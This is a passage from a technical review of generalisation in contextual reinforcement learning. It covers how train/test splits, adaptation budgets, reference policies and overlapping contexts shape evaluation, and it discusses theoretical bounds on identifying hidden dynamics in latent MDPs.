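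Raileanu and colleagues call this extrapolation, although measured by angle it looks like interpolation across a wide gap. Their description fits the coordinates (cos d, sin d), which give the two components of the current, because the training points lie on a circle and the test points lie outside their convex hull. The nearest edge of the hull is the straight line between the points at 270° and 18°. It passes cos 54° = 0.59 radii from the centre, so the middle test point is 0.41 radii beyond it.

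A new point on a circle always lies outside the convex hull of the training points on that circle. If Raileanu and colleagues had held out every second direction instead, the test points would still have been outside the hull, but by only 5% of the radius, and each would have had a training direction 18° away on both sides.

A third description takes the components one at a time. The direction 324° has components 0.81 and −0.59. In training, the agent met the first at 36° and the second at 216°, but never both together. The same is true of every test direction except 360°, whose first component is larger than any in training. This description also suits the paper's Spaceship problem, where the two components set the strengths of two electric charges that deflect a ship. The distance of 54° is therefore more informative than the label "extrapolation". The split also doesn't test stronger currents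 or charges, because all 20 points lie on the same circle.

### Leg lengths and Acrobot

Raileanu and colleagues' leg-length split is a clearer case of extrapolation than the circular split, where the agent trains on 15 different values of the tested parameter. In training, a four-legged robot always has upper legs of medium length, while each of its ankle segments is short, medium or long. Counting robots with the same number of each ankle length as one leaves 15 training robots. The four test robots have short or long upper legs, combined with short or long ankles. Because upper-leg length never varies in training, the agent has to rely on what it learned from the ankles.

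Yang and colleagues tested both interpolation and extrapolation in Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that the agent must swing above a certain height. Both masses and both lengths are normally 1, and each environment adds the same offset to all four. The training offsets are ±0.1 and ±0.3, and the test offsets are ±0.2 and ±0.35. The ±0.2 offsets are halfway between training offsets, while the ±0.35 offsets are outside the training range by only about 8% of its width.

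Yang and colleagues interpreted their results as showing robustness to dynamics outside training, but they averaged over all the test environments, so the results do not separate the two kinds of test. Although the context has four components, all the environments lie on a single line, so none of them has a heavy, short link, for instance.

### A protocol with three sets of contexts

In *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) test interpolation and extrapolation separately. For each family of environments, they draw three non-overlapping sets of 20 contexts, one for training, one for testing within the training distribution and one for testing outside it. They train each method with ten random seeds and run each trained agent for ten episodes in every context, without updating its weights.

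Returns are first averaged within each set. The averages are then rescaled using a fixed lower and upper bound for each family, so that families with different reward scales can be compared. The final result is the interquartile mean, which is the mean of the middle half of the scores, reported with a 95% confidence interval.

Many of their families have one continuous parameter, such as mass, and one binary parameter that reverses the effect of the agent's actions or swaps two of its controls. Only the continuous parameter can lie outside its training range, so the third set tests whether an agent can handle a familiar reversal at an unfamiliar mass, but not whether it can handle a new kind of reversal.

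### Environments for validation

Researchers also need separate environments for choosing settings such as the learning rate, because test environments used for this are no longer held out. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an agent can gain from environments in which it never trains. The agent trains in a few environments, and a search algorithm adjusts its training reward to raise its average score in a larger validation set. The algorithm receives only the scores, not the transitions. In separate test environments, the resulting policies did about as well as policies trained directly on both the training and validation environments. Repeatedly adjusting a method after looking at its test scores may accidentally produce a similar benefit.

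Yang and colleagues used the same four Acrobot environments for training and validation. Raileanu and colleagues selected their models on new trajectories from the training environments. Both choices keep the test set out of model selection, but neither shows which settings generalise best. To find those settings, the validation contexts should differ from the training contexts in the same way as the test contexts do. In the circular split, this would mean using some of the 15 training directions for validation instead. Benad and colleagues largely avoided the problem by keeping the standard settings of their underlying learning algorithm.

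### How much adaptation the test allows

Two methods can face the same split with very different opportunities to adapt.

| Budget | What the agent can use in the test environment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | the current state | one policy trained on all environments, a baseline of Raileanu and colleagues |
| First few steps | 1 to 4 transitions, after which the estimate stays fixed | the main method of Raileanu and colleagues |
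| One episode | recent transitions, throughout the scored episode | Benad and colleagues |
| Unscored experience | a trajectory collected before the test | Belief-FB |
| Several episodes | transitions and rewards from earlier episodes | the more than 20 episodes in the wind problem of Grigsby and colleagues |
| Gradient steps | test data, to change the network's weights | MAML |

Kirk and colleagues count the first three as zero-shot. Their definition is stricter than a ban on changing the weights because it excludes any data from the test environment before the scored episode. It allows memory within the episode.

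Giving methods the same number of environment steps doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Yang and colleagues and Raileanu and colleagues compared their methods with MAML, which trains a network to improve after a small number of gradient steps. They gave MAML one gradient step, using a trajectory as long as the one from which their own methods inferred the context. MAML had the advantage of using rewards and changing its weights, but the gradient step probably achieved little in Yang and colleagues' navigation problem, where rewards are sparse and delayed. Computing time can also differ. Another of Yang and colleagues' baselines trained a new policy on simulated episodes during the test, which took about 10,000 times as long as their own method.

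The protocol must also specify whether exploratory steps count towards the score. In the corridor with reversible keys, if an agent with memory could try a key before the scored episode, it would need 5 steps instead of an average of 6, as if it had known the hidden bit from the start. Yang and colleagues and Raileanu and colleagues both include the exploratory steps in the scored episode, so a longer probe leaves less time for the task. Belief-FB receives a random trajectory that does not count towards its score.

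### Reference policies

A return is hard to interpret without knowing what is achievable in the same environment. Benjamins and colleagues define the optimality gap of a policy π as

OG = E_c[G(c,π*) − G(c,π)]

where G(c,π) is the return of π in context c, π* is the optimal policy for that context, and the average is over the test contexts. The optimal return is usually unknown, so they approximate it by training a separate agent in each context.

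Raileanu and colleagues also use such specialists as an upper bound, training each one for 3 million steps. A specialist can still be far from optimal, so an adaptive agent could beat this supposed upper bound. In one set of environments, they tested each specialist in every environment. In environment 1, the specialist trained there earned 598, while the one trained in environment 5 earned 935.

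Yang and colleagues instead compare their agent with a context-aware policy trained on the same environments. This comparison is a better measure of how much performance an agent loses by having to infer the context. But in their simulated HIV treatment problem, the context-aware policy did no better than one trained without the context, possibly because it had seen too few examples of the 12 hidden parameters. In Benad and colleagues' tests, an agent that inferred the context even outscored the context-aware baselines. And agents without the context may be unable to match a perfect context-aware policy, as in the corridor.

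Many studies also report the generalisation gap, which is the average return in training environments minus that in test environments. Kirk and colleagues recommend using it only alongside test performance, because a policy that acts at random in both sets is likely to have a gap of zero. The gap is also misleading if the test environments are harder, since even an optimal policy would then earn less in them. Comparing the agent with a good reference policy in each environment avoids this problem.

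### What an average can hide

Suppose one agent earns 80% of the achievable return in each of 20 contexts, while another earns all of it in 16 contexts and nothing in 4. Both average 80%, but if the contexts were patients, the second agent would fail a fifth of them. An interquartile mean over contexts would rank the second agent higher, because dropping the five lowest and five highest scores removes all four failures. Benad and colleagues avoid this by averaging over contexts before taking the interquartile mean, but that mean can still discard whole training runs that failed or, when they pool all families, a family in which a method always fails.

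Benjamins and colleagues found a similar problem in CartPole. They trained one agent on 64 pole lengths without giving it the length as an input, and compared it with 64 specialists. The general agent's mean return was at least 30 points lower, which they did not consider a large drop, but it completed about 40% fewer episodes.

The average score also depends on how failures are counted. Yang and colleagues count an unsolved navigation episode as 50 steps, so an agent that solves half of its episodes in 10 steps and fails the rest averages 30 steps, the same as an agent that always takes 30. Where every environment matters, as in Raskin and Sankur's model, the worst score is more important than the average. Benad and colleagues also publish results for each context, which show how performance changes as contexts move away from the training range.

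## When does a test require adaptation at all?

A test in held-out environments measures adaptation only if an agent that doesn't adapt would do worse. However different the dynamics are, a memoryless policy can sometimes score as well as an agent that infers the context. This can happen because one policy suits every environment or because the current state already reveals the context.

### One policy for every environment

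Irpan and Song (2019) argued in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* that a benchmark should have a single policy that is optimal in all its training and test environments. Image classification meets the equivalent condition automatically, since a picture of a dog still shows a dog when its brightness changes. The condition also holds if the environments are copies of one MDP that differ only in the random seed that fixes the starting state. The optimal policy for the original MDP is then optimal in every copy, including those not seen in training.

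Hidden changes in the dynamics can violate this principle. In many simulated robot tasks, the agent observes only the position and velocity of each joint. Gravity and friction affect the acceleration, which a single observation doesn't show, so a memoryless policy has to act the same way under high and low gravity. Some policy still has the highest average return, but it may not be optimal in any individual environment. Irpan and Song accept that such a policy may be good enough in practice.

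They propose giving the policy the information it needs, either by adding the context to the state or by letting the policy use its history. Adding the context restores the principle completely, while memory usually restores it only approximately because the agent must act before it has learned anything. In the corridor with reversible keys, for example, the first key press is a guess.

A test requires adaptation only if no memoryless policy is optimal in every environment, since memory cannot improve on a policy that is. Irpan and Song treat such a test as flawed because it violates their principle of unchanged optimality.

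Benjamins and colleagues proved that for any two contexts, either one memoryless policy is optimal in both or there is a "conflict state" in which the optimal actions differ. They add that a single policy can avoid such conflicts if its observations happen to encode the context. A conflict also does no harm if the optimal policy for at least one of the contexts never visits that state.

### A cart that has to stop

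Suppose a cart on a frictionless track has a motor with a known maximum force, but the cart's mass varies between episodes and the agent cannot observe it. If the cart only has to cross a finish line as soon as possible, full force is best for every mass.

If the cart has to stop on the line and always starts from rest at the same distance, the fastest solution for any mass is to accelerate at full force to the halfway point and then brake at full force. A heavy cart brakes more slowly, but it also reaches the halfway point with less speed. A memoryless policy that uses only the position is therefore optimal for every mass, even masses far outside the training range.

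This changes if the starting speed varies. The cart has to start braking when

v² = 2a(D − x)

where v is its speed, x is the distance covered, D is the total distance and a is the maximum acceleration, which depends on the mass. On a track of 100 metres, consider a cart that has covered 25 metres and is moving at 12.2 metres per second. If a is 1 m/s², it has to brake immediately, but if a is 2 m/s², it should keep accelerating. The first cart could have started at 10 metres per second and the second at 7.1, so the current state does not distinguish them. An agent with memory can compare two successive speeds and calculate a.

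Both versions of the stopping task can have the same masses, reward and split between training and test environments. The starting speeds determine whether the test requires adaptation.

### Overlapping and non-overlapping contexts

Most physical changes affect the optimal actions at least slightly, so whether a test requires adaptation depends on how much a single policy loses by not adapting. Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues illustrated this in *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023) with an agent that has to enter a circle whose location depends on the context. If the possible circles overlap, a policy that heads for the shared area does almost as well as one that knows the context. If they lie in different directions, a policy that doesn't know the context has to visit them one after another and can do arbitrarily worse than one that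 does. Their formal result concerns changes in goal location, which affect the reward rather than the dynamics, but they expect the idea to carry over to other problems.

Benad and colleagues apply the same distinction to dynamics in their Actuator Inversion Benchmark, named after tasks in which a hidden bit reverses the effect of a robot's motors. They call a set of contexts non-overlapping if there is some ε > 0 such that every memoryless policy π without the context satisfies

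max_c [J_c(π*_c) − J_c(π)] ≥ ε

Here J_c(π) is the policy's rescaled return in context c, and π*_c is an optimal policy for that context. Every such policy therefore loses at least ε in some context. All other sets are overlapping.

Since ε can be tiny, the definition, read literally, would classify many families with varying mass or gravity as non-overlapping. The size of the loss is more informative than the label. In practice, Benad and colleagues assigned the labels by considering whether the controls were incompatible and how well strong agents performed without the context. These agents' poor scores on non-overlapping tasks are therefore partly a result of the labelling.

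Whether a test requires adaptation can also depend on the range of a parameter. In one of their tasks, the agent has to keep a number x near zero, and its action a changes x at the rate c₁a + c₂a². Both coefficients lie between −5 and 5 in training. The sign of c₁ determines which way a small action moves x, so a memoryless policy cannot be right for both signs. If c₁ ranged only from 1 to 5, however, an action of −0.1 would always lower x and an action of 0.1 would always raise it. One policy that used such small actions would then work in every environment, although it would be slow in some.

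Benad and colleagues also give a condition under which no memoryless policy can do well on average across normal and reversed controls. Reversing the controls has the same effect as replacing the policy with its mirror image, which always takes the opposite action. The policy's average return over the two environments is therefore the average of its own return and its mirror image's return, both under normal controls. If the policy and its mirror image cannot both do well, as with always pressing A and always pressing B in the corridor, this average is low. The proof assumes this conflict exists and does not cover policies with memory.

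### Scores on the Actuator Inversion Benchmark

The published scores cover 14 tasks, 5 overlapping and 9 non-overlapping. The table compares three agents: a memoryless policy trained with domain randomization, a policy that receives the true context as an extra input, and Amago, a recurrent agent that does not receive the context. A score of 1 corresponds to the upper bound on each task's return. The pooled scores average over all three sets of contexts, including the training set. The last two columns cover only the test contexts outside the training distribution.

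| Agent | Overlapping, pooled | Non-overlapping, pooled | Overlapping, outside | Non-overlapping, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization, no memory | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| True context as input | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Amago | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

On the overlapping tasks, neither the true context nor memory made much difference. All three agents did worse outside the training range, but performance dropped as much for the policy with the true context as for the one without it. A drop in performance under unfamiliar dynamics is therefore not evidence that an agent failed to identify them. The test environments may be harder, or the agent may choose poor actions even when it is given the context.

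On the non-overlapping tasks, domain randomization scored far lower than the other two. Amago almost matched the policy with the true context, so memory can replace the context there. But Amago also uses a different learning algorithm and a much larger network than the other agents, which confounds the comparison. All the reversals and swaps had also appeared in training.

Two versions of one task show the contrast more directly. The agent pushes a point mass to a goal for a return between 0 and 100. When mass and friction varied, domain randomization scored 69 and a policy given the true context scored 65. When mass varied and a hidden bit reversed the force, domain randomization scored 16 and the policy given the true context scored 72.

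The true context has some value on overlapping tasks. A second context-aware policy, which uses the context to generate some of its network's weights, scored 0.75 on them. Benad and colleagues' own method, which infers the context from recent transitions, scored 0.76 on overlapping tasks and 0.80 on non-overlapping ones. The possible gain on overlapping tasks is small enough that differences in network design can hide it.

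Benjamins and colleagues found similar variation between tasks when they added the context to an agent's observations. In a simulated walker with varying viscosity, the agent with the context learned faster and reached a higher final return than the agent without it. In Pendulum, where the agent swings up a pole of varying length, the context hardly changed the mean return. The agents with the context did better on some unseen lengths, but the agent without it did far better on others.

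### How much the current state leaves hidden

The cart that always starts from rest shows how a state can reveal the context without any memory, since its position and speed together determine its acceleration. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, developed a measure of what remains hidden. They call it predictive headroom and define it as the conditional mutual information between the context θ and the next state, given the current state and action:

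I(θ; s'|s,a) = E[ln T_θ(s'|s,a) − ln T̄(s'|s,a)]

T_θ is the transition function for context θ. T̄ is the average of these functions, weighted by how likely each context is given that the agent is in state s and takes action a. T̄ is the best possible prediction for a model that is given only s and a, so the headroom is the largest average improvement in prediction that revealing the context can bring. Headroom is measured in nats, which are based on natural logarithms. A headroom of 0.7 nats means that knowing the context roughly doubles the geometric average of the probability that the model assigns to the actual next state.

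Headroom can be low because the dynamics hardly differ where the agent goes, or because the states it reaches reveal the context. To separate these causes, Smirnov and colleagues calculate two other quantities. The fixed reference compares the dynamics over a fixed set of states and actions, weighting each context by its original probability. The matched reference keeps those weights but uses the states and actions the agent visited. Headroom also uses the visited states and actions, but updates the context weights.

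They tested three environments:

- In Wind, an agent moves around an empty room of 6 × 6 cells. After each action, a hidden wind may push it one cell along each axis, unless a wall blocks it.
- Resistance uses the same room, but actions fail with a hidden probability between 0 and 0.9.
- In Attractor, a point mass starts at rest near the centre of a square and one of four hidden corners pulls it.

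The dataset for each setting contains 5,000 episodes of uniformly random actions, with up to 256 steps per episode in the room and 50 in Attractor.

| Environment | Fixed reference | Matched reference | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Resistance | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Attractor | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

The winds' effects differ greatly when compared over the whole room. Comparing them only in visited states reduces the difference by 29%, partly because an agent against the downwind wall doesn't drift any further. Updating the weights removes 88% of the remaining difference, because the wind carries the agent to one side and the agent's position then indicates the wind's direction. Knowing the wind raises the probability of the actual next state by only about 8%.

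Resistance has low headroom for a different reason. Its three figures are almost equal, so the agent's position reveals little, but a single action reveals little about a failure rate anyway. Even if the agent could always see whether an action failed, it would gain only 0.15 nats here. Four of the seven actions, such as picking up an object, do nothing in an empty room whether they fail or not, which lowers the figure further.

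Smirnov and colleagues then moved the agent to a random position and direction at regular intervals without changing the wind. Resetting every 10 steps raised the headroom from 0.078 to 0.411, and resetting every 2 steps raised it to 0.723. In Attractor, resetting both position and velocity every 10 steps raised it from 0.112 to 0.473, but resetting only the position raised it to 0.143, because the velocity still indicated which corner was pulling. The resets also changed which states the agent visited, so they do not isolate the effect of erasing the evidence.

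These measurements concern one-step predictions in simulations with known transition functions. Smirnov and colleagues did not train policies or measure returns. A trained agent visits different states from one that acts at random, so headroom has to be measured separately for trained agents. Even when headroom is low, a context encoder may help a network learn, since a real model can fail to use all the information in its inputs.

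### Better predictions and better actions

Headroom can be high even when the agent doesn't need the context to act well. Suppose the corridor had a goal at both ends. Always pressing A would then reach a goal in 5 steps whether or not the keys were reversed, so knowing the hidden bit wouldn't help. If the agent pressed keys at random, the headroom would be ln 2 = 0.69 nats at every step, the most that one hidden bit allows. If it always pressed A, only the first move would be unpredictable, because the side of the corridor it was on would reveal the bit from then on. The average headroom would fall to 0.14 nats, even though the environments were the same.

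The context can also strongly affect which action is best while barely affecting predictions. Suppose the state in the earlier example, which gives a reward of 1 per step and which the agent leaves permanently with probability 1 − p, has p equal to either 1 or 0.99 with equal probability. Let the discount factor be 0.99, and add a safe alternative that gives a reward of 0.75 per step forever. The risky state is worth 100 if p is 1 and about 50 if p is 0.99, while the alternative is worth 75. An agent that knows p averages 87.5, compared with about 75 for one that doesn't, but one step in the risky state provides only 0.0035 nats of information about p.

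Memory would not close this gap. Each step the agent survives makes p = 1 more likely, so it has no reason to leave, and the event that proves p is 0.99 also ends its rewards. An agent can therefore benefit from being given the context even when it could not obtain that benefit by adapting.

Benad and colleagues also found that some information about the dynamics did not affect the return. In their point-mass task with reversible force, the agent's return reached its maximum at about the time its dynamics embedding identified the reversal. The embedding kept gaining information about the mass, but the return did not rise further. In a task where a two-link arm reaches for a small target, the return kept rising as the embedding gained information about arm length, probably because the correct movements depend on the length.

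An encoder trained only to predict transitions can therefore use capacity to encode differences that don't affect the best action. Biedenkapp describes an alternative by Ndir and colleagues that learns the factors that matter in the states a policy will visit, instead of estimating how the context affects the dynamics in every state.

### A checklist for reading a reported gain

- Compare the adaptive agent with a memoryless policy trained on the same environments and with a policy that has more information. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, call an environment "memory improvable" if there is a gap between two such policies and other factors are roughly equal. Without a gap, a gain probably has another cause.

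- Check that the upper reference is achievable. In the game Battleship, a player who sees the hidden ships will beat one who merely remembers every shot, so Tao and colleagues treat perfect memory as the level that an agent with memory should be able to match. Knowing the true context from the start is like seeing the ships.

- Look for other differences between the agents. In several robot tasks, Tao and colleagues found that recurrent agents with some of the state hidden outperformed memoryless agents that saw all of it. Missing information cannot explain that result. Wider networks and more parallel copies of the environment also raised scores.

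- Ask whether the starting states, the episode length or the agent's position and velocity reveal the context. If researchers report headroom, they should measure it on the trained agent's own episodes.

- Look for separate scores on training and test environments, and on overlapping and non-overlapping tasks.

- See what happens when the agent receives misleading evidence. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) describes a world model that receives example transitions before it makes predictions. Examples that followed the correct rule helped even when they came from a different layout, but examples of a wrong rule in the same layout made performance worse than having no examples. Mismatching the actions and outcomes reduced the benefit, and repeating a single valid transition gave little. If such changes make no difference, the agent is probably not using the evidence to infer the dynamics.

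- Check whether the gain is in prediction error or in return. Only a higher return shows that the agent chose better actions.

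## How much can an agent learn about its environment within one episode?

When a test does require adaptation, the agent has to identify its environment during the same episode on which it is scored. In the corridor with reversible keys, this took one step because the keys were perfectly reliable. If the keys are unreliable, the agent needs more steps to identify the same hidden bit and may not have enough left to use what it learns.

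### A corridor with unreliable keys

Suppose each key moves the agent in its intended direction with probability 0.7 and in the opposite direction with probability 0.3. A hidden bit still determines which key is meant to go right. If the agent presses A and moves right, that outcome has probability 0.7 if A is meant to go right and 0.3 if it is meant to go left, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that A is meant to go right by 7/3. If the agent presses A and moves left, the rule multiplies those odds by 3/7. Opposite observations cancel, so the agent only has to remember the lead, which is the number of observations in favour of one value of the bit minus the number in favour of the other.

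Starting from even odds, an agent needs a lead of 6 to be 99% sure, because a lead of 5 gives 98.6% confidence and a lead of 6 gives 99.4%. The lead in favour of the true value grows by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per step on average, so reaching 6 takes about 6/0.4 = 15 steps. An agent that had to fix the number of observations in advance would need 31 to pick the right value 99% of the time. After 4 observations, it would be right only 78% of the time.

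Fifteen steps are a small part of a 1,000-step episode but most of a 20-step one. In the eleven-cell corridor, an agent that knows the bit needs 12.5 steps on average to reach the goal, because it slips backwards on 30% of its moves. An agent that alternated between the keys until it was 99% sure of the bit before heading for the goal would take about twice as long.

But the agent can learn while heading for the goal, because both keys are equally informative. If it always presses the key it currently estimates is more likely to move it right, it needs 18 steps on average, and in 29% of episodes it reaches the goal without ever being 99% sure of the bit.

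| Agent | Reliable keys, goal 5 cells away | Unreliable keys, goal 5 cells away | Unreliable keys, goal 50 cells away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the bit | 5 | 12.5 | 125 |
| Remembers the lead | 6 | 18 | 131 |
| Tosses a coin at every step | 80 | 80 | 7,550 |

In a long corridor, the delay from not knowing the bit levels off at 6.25 steps. On average, the agent spends 2.5 steps with a lead of zero, when it has to guess and loses 0.4 cells per step compared with pressing the correct key. It spends another 1.875 steps with a lead for the wrong value, losing 0.8 cells on each. It therefore falls 2.5 cells behind, which takes 6.25 steps to make up at 0.4 cells per step.

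### Separation and identification time

The total variation distance δ between two next-state distributions is half their L1 distance, so it ranges from 0 to 1. For the unreliable keys, δ is 0.4 in every cell for both keys. The delay in a long corridor is 1/δ² steps, however reliable the keys are.

| Probability that a key works as intended | δ | Average steps to 99% confidence | Delay in a long corridor |
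|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 15 | 6 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 225 | 100 |

The square appears because a smaller δ has two effects. Fewer observations favour the true value, and each observation changes the odds by less.

Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, generalised this to M environments. They assumed strong separation, which means that any two environments have next-state distributions at least δ apart in total variation distance for every state and action. The agent then gathers evidence whatever it does. If it knows the M transition functions and picks the most likely environment after n transitions, its probability of error is at most

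M · exp(−δ²n/2)

The error falls exponentially with n, so about 2·log(M/ε)/δ² transitions are enough to reduce it to ε. Doubling the number of environments adds only a constant number of transitions, but halving δ quadruples the number needed. The bound is somewhat loose. For the unreliable keys, it guarantees 99% accuracy only after 67 transitions, although 31 are enough.

The same quantity determines how long episodes must be for an agent to learn such a family from experience. Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues proved that episodes must last at least on the order of log(M/ε)/δ² steps for an algorithm to learn a policy within ε of the optimum for every strongly separated family, using a polynomial number of episodes. Slightly longer episodes suffice. When episodes are much shorter, around log(M)/δ steps, the number needed can grow exponentially with episode length.

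Environments with deterministic dynamics are much easier to tell apart. If the same action in the same state leads to different next states in two environments, observing the result once rules one of them out. Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues call a family N-step decodable if any sequence of N states, with the actions between them, is possible in at most one environment. The corridor with reliable keys is 2-step decodable. For N-step decodable families, episodes of 2N steps are long enough for efficient learning, however many environments there are.

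An agent may need only a few transitions to identify the dynamics of a physics simulator. If the simulator computes the next state exactly, even a tiny change in friction alters the result, so an ideal observer could calculate the friction from one step in which the robot slides. On a real robot, noise in the motors or sensors can hide such a small difference, and the agent then has to average over many steps. Fast identification in simulation may therefore depend on precision that the real system lacks.

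### Guarantees for a known family

In most families of environments, only some states and actions reveal the context. A robot, for example, learns nothing about a patch of ice until it steps on it. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu et al., 2021) therefore uses a weaker form of separation, in which the transition distributions of any two environments must differ by an L1 distance of at least δ for at least one state-action pair.

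They modelled a simulator as a set of environments with finitely many states and actions, a common starting state, and a reward between 0 and 1 per step. The real environment is in the set, but the agent doesn't know which one it is. They assumed that domain randomization finds exactly the history-dependent policy with the highest average return over the set, with every environment equally likely. The policy's loss is the difference between its return in the real environment and the return of the best policy for that environment, over an episode of H steps.

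Most of their results also require a bounded diameter, which means that in every environment, the agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average by following a suitable policy. The table gives the results for M environments with S states.

| Separation | Diameter | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| L1 distance at least δ at one or more state–action pairs | at most D | at most order DM³ · log(MH) · log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴ |
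| none required | at most D | at most order D√(M³H · log(MH)) |
| none required | at most D | at least order √(DMH) for any policy, in the worst case |
| none required | unbounded | order H in the worst case |

An agent can lose at most H in total, so the policy in the last row may be nearly worthless. In the first two rows, the average loss per step approaches zero as the episode gets longer. The total loss grows only as a power of log H with separation, but can grow as √H without it. The third row shows that no policy can avoid √H growth in every family.

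The √H rate describes a worst case in which each H has its own set of environments, chosen to be just too similar to tell apart in H steps. Any fixed, finite set of distinct environments has some positive separation, so the first row applies once H is large enough, and the agent stops losing at the √H rate.

The bounds describe how the loss grows but are much larger than the loss itself. Suppose the corridor with unreliable keys gave a reward of 1 for each step in the goal cell instead of ending the episode there. It would have M = 2, S = 11, an L1 separation of 0.8 and a diameter of about 23. If the unstated constant is 1, the bound with separation exceeds the episode length H until H reaches about 2 million steps, and the bound without separation exceeds it until about 50,000. In the original corridor, not knowing the bit adds about 6 steps. Chen, Hu and colleagues note that the dependence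 on M and δ may not be tight.

### How the proof works

Nobody knows what the best average policy does, so Chen, Hu and colleagues designed a simpler policy whose loss they could calculate. They then showed that the best average policy cannot be much worse.

The simpler policy eliminates candidate environments by comparing them two at a time. It finds the state and action where the two differ most and goes there to collect samples. The fastest route there depends on the true environment, which is still unknown, so the policy tries each candidate's fastest route in turn, for 2D steps each. The true environment's route reaches the state at least half the time, so each sample takes at most about 8MD steps on average. After collecting on the order of 1/δ⁴ samples, times logarithmic factors, the policy discards whichever of the two fits them less well.

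After M − 1 such comparisons, one candidate is left, and the agent follows the optimal policy for it. This candidate is the true environment with probability at least 1 − 1/H. Since the agent loses at most H if it is wrong, mistakes add at most about 1 to the expected loss. The search may also leave the agent in a bad state, but the bounded diameter limits the loss from getting back. The total loss is at most C, which is of order DM²/δ⁴ times logarithmic factors.

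The simpler policy loses at most C in every environment, so its average loss is at most C. The policy with the lowest average loss does at least as well on average, so its losses over all M environments add up to at most MC. No loss can be negative, so its loss in any single environment is also at most MC. This step raises the bound from M² to M³. It also reflects a weakness of training for the average, because the resulting policy may do badly in one environment in order to do slightly better in the others.

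Without separation, the agent may never be able to identify the true environment. The simpler policy then chooses the candidate environment with the highest predicted average reward and acts as if it were the true one. If the prediction is correct, the agent loses no reward. If it is too high, the observed transitions gradually depart from the predicted ones, and the agent discards the candidate once the discrepancy is too large to be chance. Random fluctuations over t steps are of order √t, so the agent can lose about that much reward before it detects the error.

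The lower bound relies on this delay. In each environment, most actions return the agent to a rewarding state with the same probability, but one action, which differs between environments, does so slightly more often. Its advantage can be set small enough that the episode ends before the agent identifies the action, but large enough that the missed reward adds up to a loss of order √H.

### Memory and a way back

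These guarantees apply to policies with memory, since a memoryless policy cannot eliminate candidates. Kwon and colleagues note that when rewards are never negative, the best memoryless policy achieves at least 1/M of the best history-dependent policy's return, because it can specialise in one environment. With two environments, this guarantees half the return, but the loss may still be proportional to H.

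The loss from having no memory can even be unlimited. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give the example of a system

x_{t+1} = a·x_t + u_t

where u is the agent's action and a is either 1.1 or −1.1. Left alone, x grows without limit. A memoryless linear controller u_t = k·x_t stops this only if a + k lies between −1 and 1. For a = 1.1, k must lie between −2.1 and −0.1, and for a = −1.1 it must lie between 0.1 and 2.1, so no k works for both. But the controller u_t = −0.21·x_{t−1}, which remembers one previous state, stabilises both systems. It never estimates a. It works because x moves by a factor of about a² over two steps, and a² is 1.21 whatever the sign of a.

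A bounded diameter is necessary because without one, the agent may be unable to undo an experiment. Chen, Hu and colleagues illustrate this with what amounts to a room with M doors. Behind one door, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, and behind the others it receives nothing. The right door depends on the environment, and the agent can never come back out after choosing one. It can only guess, so with ten doors it loses about 90% of the achievable return on average.

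As in the earlier example of the risky state, the agent gets the evidence too late to use it. A harmless test before the choice would let the agent avoid the loss, even though it still couldn't undo its choice of door. Whether an agent can probe safely therefore depends on what it can learn before it has to commit.

A way back may also be too long to help. If a robot needs 200 steps to stand up after a fall, D is at least 200, and one fall uses up most of a 250-step episode. Probing sacrifices little reward when the informative actions are also useful ones, as in the corridor. Between these extremes, the agent has to weigh the reward it gives up by probing against what it expects to gain in the remaining steps. Learned probing policies are meant to make this trade-off well.

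### Learning the family is a harder problem

So far the agent has known the transition function of every candidate environment and only had to find out which one applied. The task can be far harder if the agent has to learn those functions from episodes whose contexts remain hidden. Kwon and colleagues proved that, for some families of M environments with S states and A actions, finding a policy within ε of the optimum requires at least on the order of (SA/M)^M/ε² episodes.

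Their example resembles a combination lock. The agent takes M actions, and only one sequence leads to a reward, in only one of the M environments. In that environment, any wrong action leads to a dead end. For each step before the last, one of the other environments does the opposite, so the correct action leads to a dead end and any other action lets the agent continue. As a result, every wrong sequence produces dead ends at the same rate at every step, and the agent can never tell from a failure which action was wrong.

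With ten actions and four environments, there are 10,000 sequences to try. An agent that already knows the family of environments can enter the right sequence without searching. The environments in this example also differ in their final reward, but adding a winning state that only one of them can reach turns this into a difference in dynamics.

The task becomes much easier if the agent learns after each episode which environment it was in. It can then focus on episodes from the environment with the reward, where a dead end shows that the last action was wrong. It needs at most 10 attempts per action, or 40 such episodes in total. Kwon and colleagues showed that with this information, a polynomial number of episodes is enough for any family. A simulator can always provide this information, because the designer sets the context. The exponential lower bound therefore applies to learning from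 unlabelled real episodes, such as patients' records, and not to training in a simulator that records the context.

Kwon and colleagues left open whether an agent could learn every family without labels in a number of episodes that is polynomial when M is fixed. *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (Kwon, Mannor and colleagues, 2024) showed that it can, without assuming separation. However, the exponent in their bound is 2M − 1. With two environments, ten states, ten actions and ten steps per episode, the main factor in the bound is already above 10⁵⁴, so the result answers the theoretical question but does not provide a practical method. In the analysis by Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues, strong separation and sufficiently long episodes reduce the number of episodes to order M²S⁴A²H⁴/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

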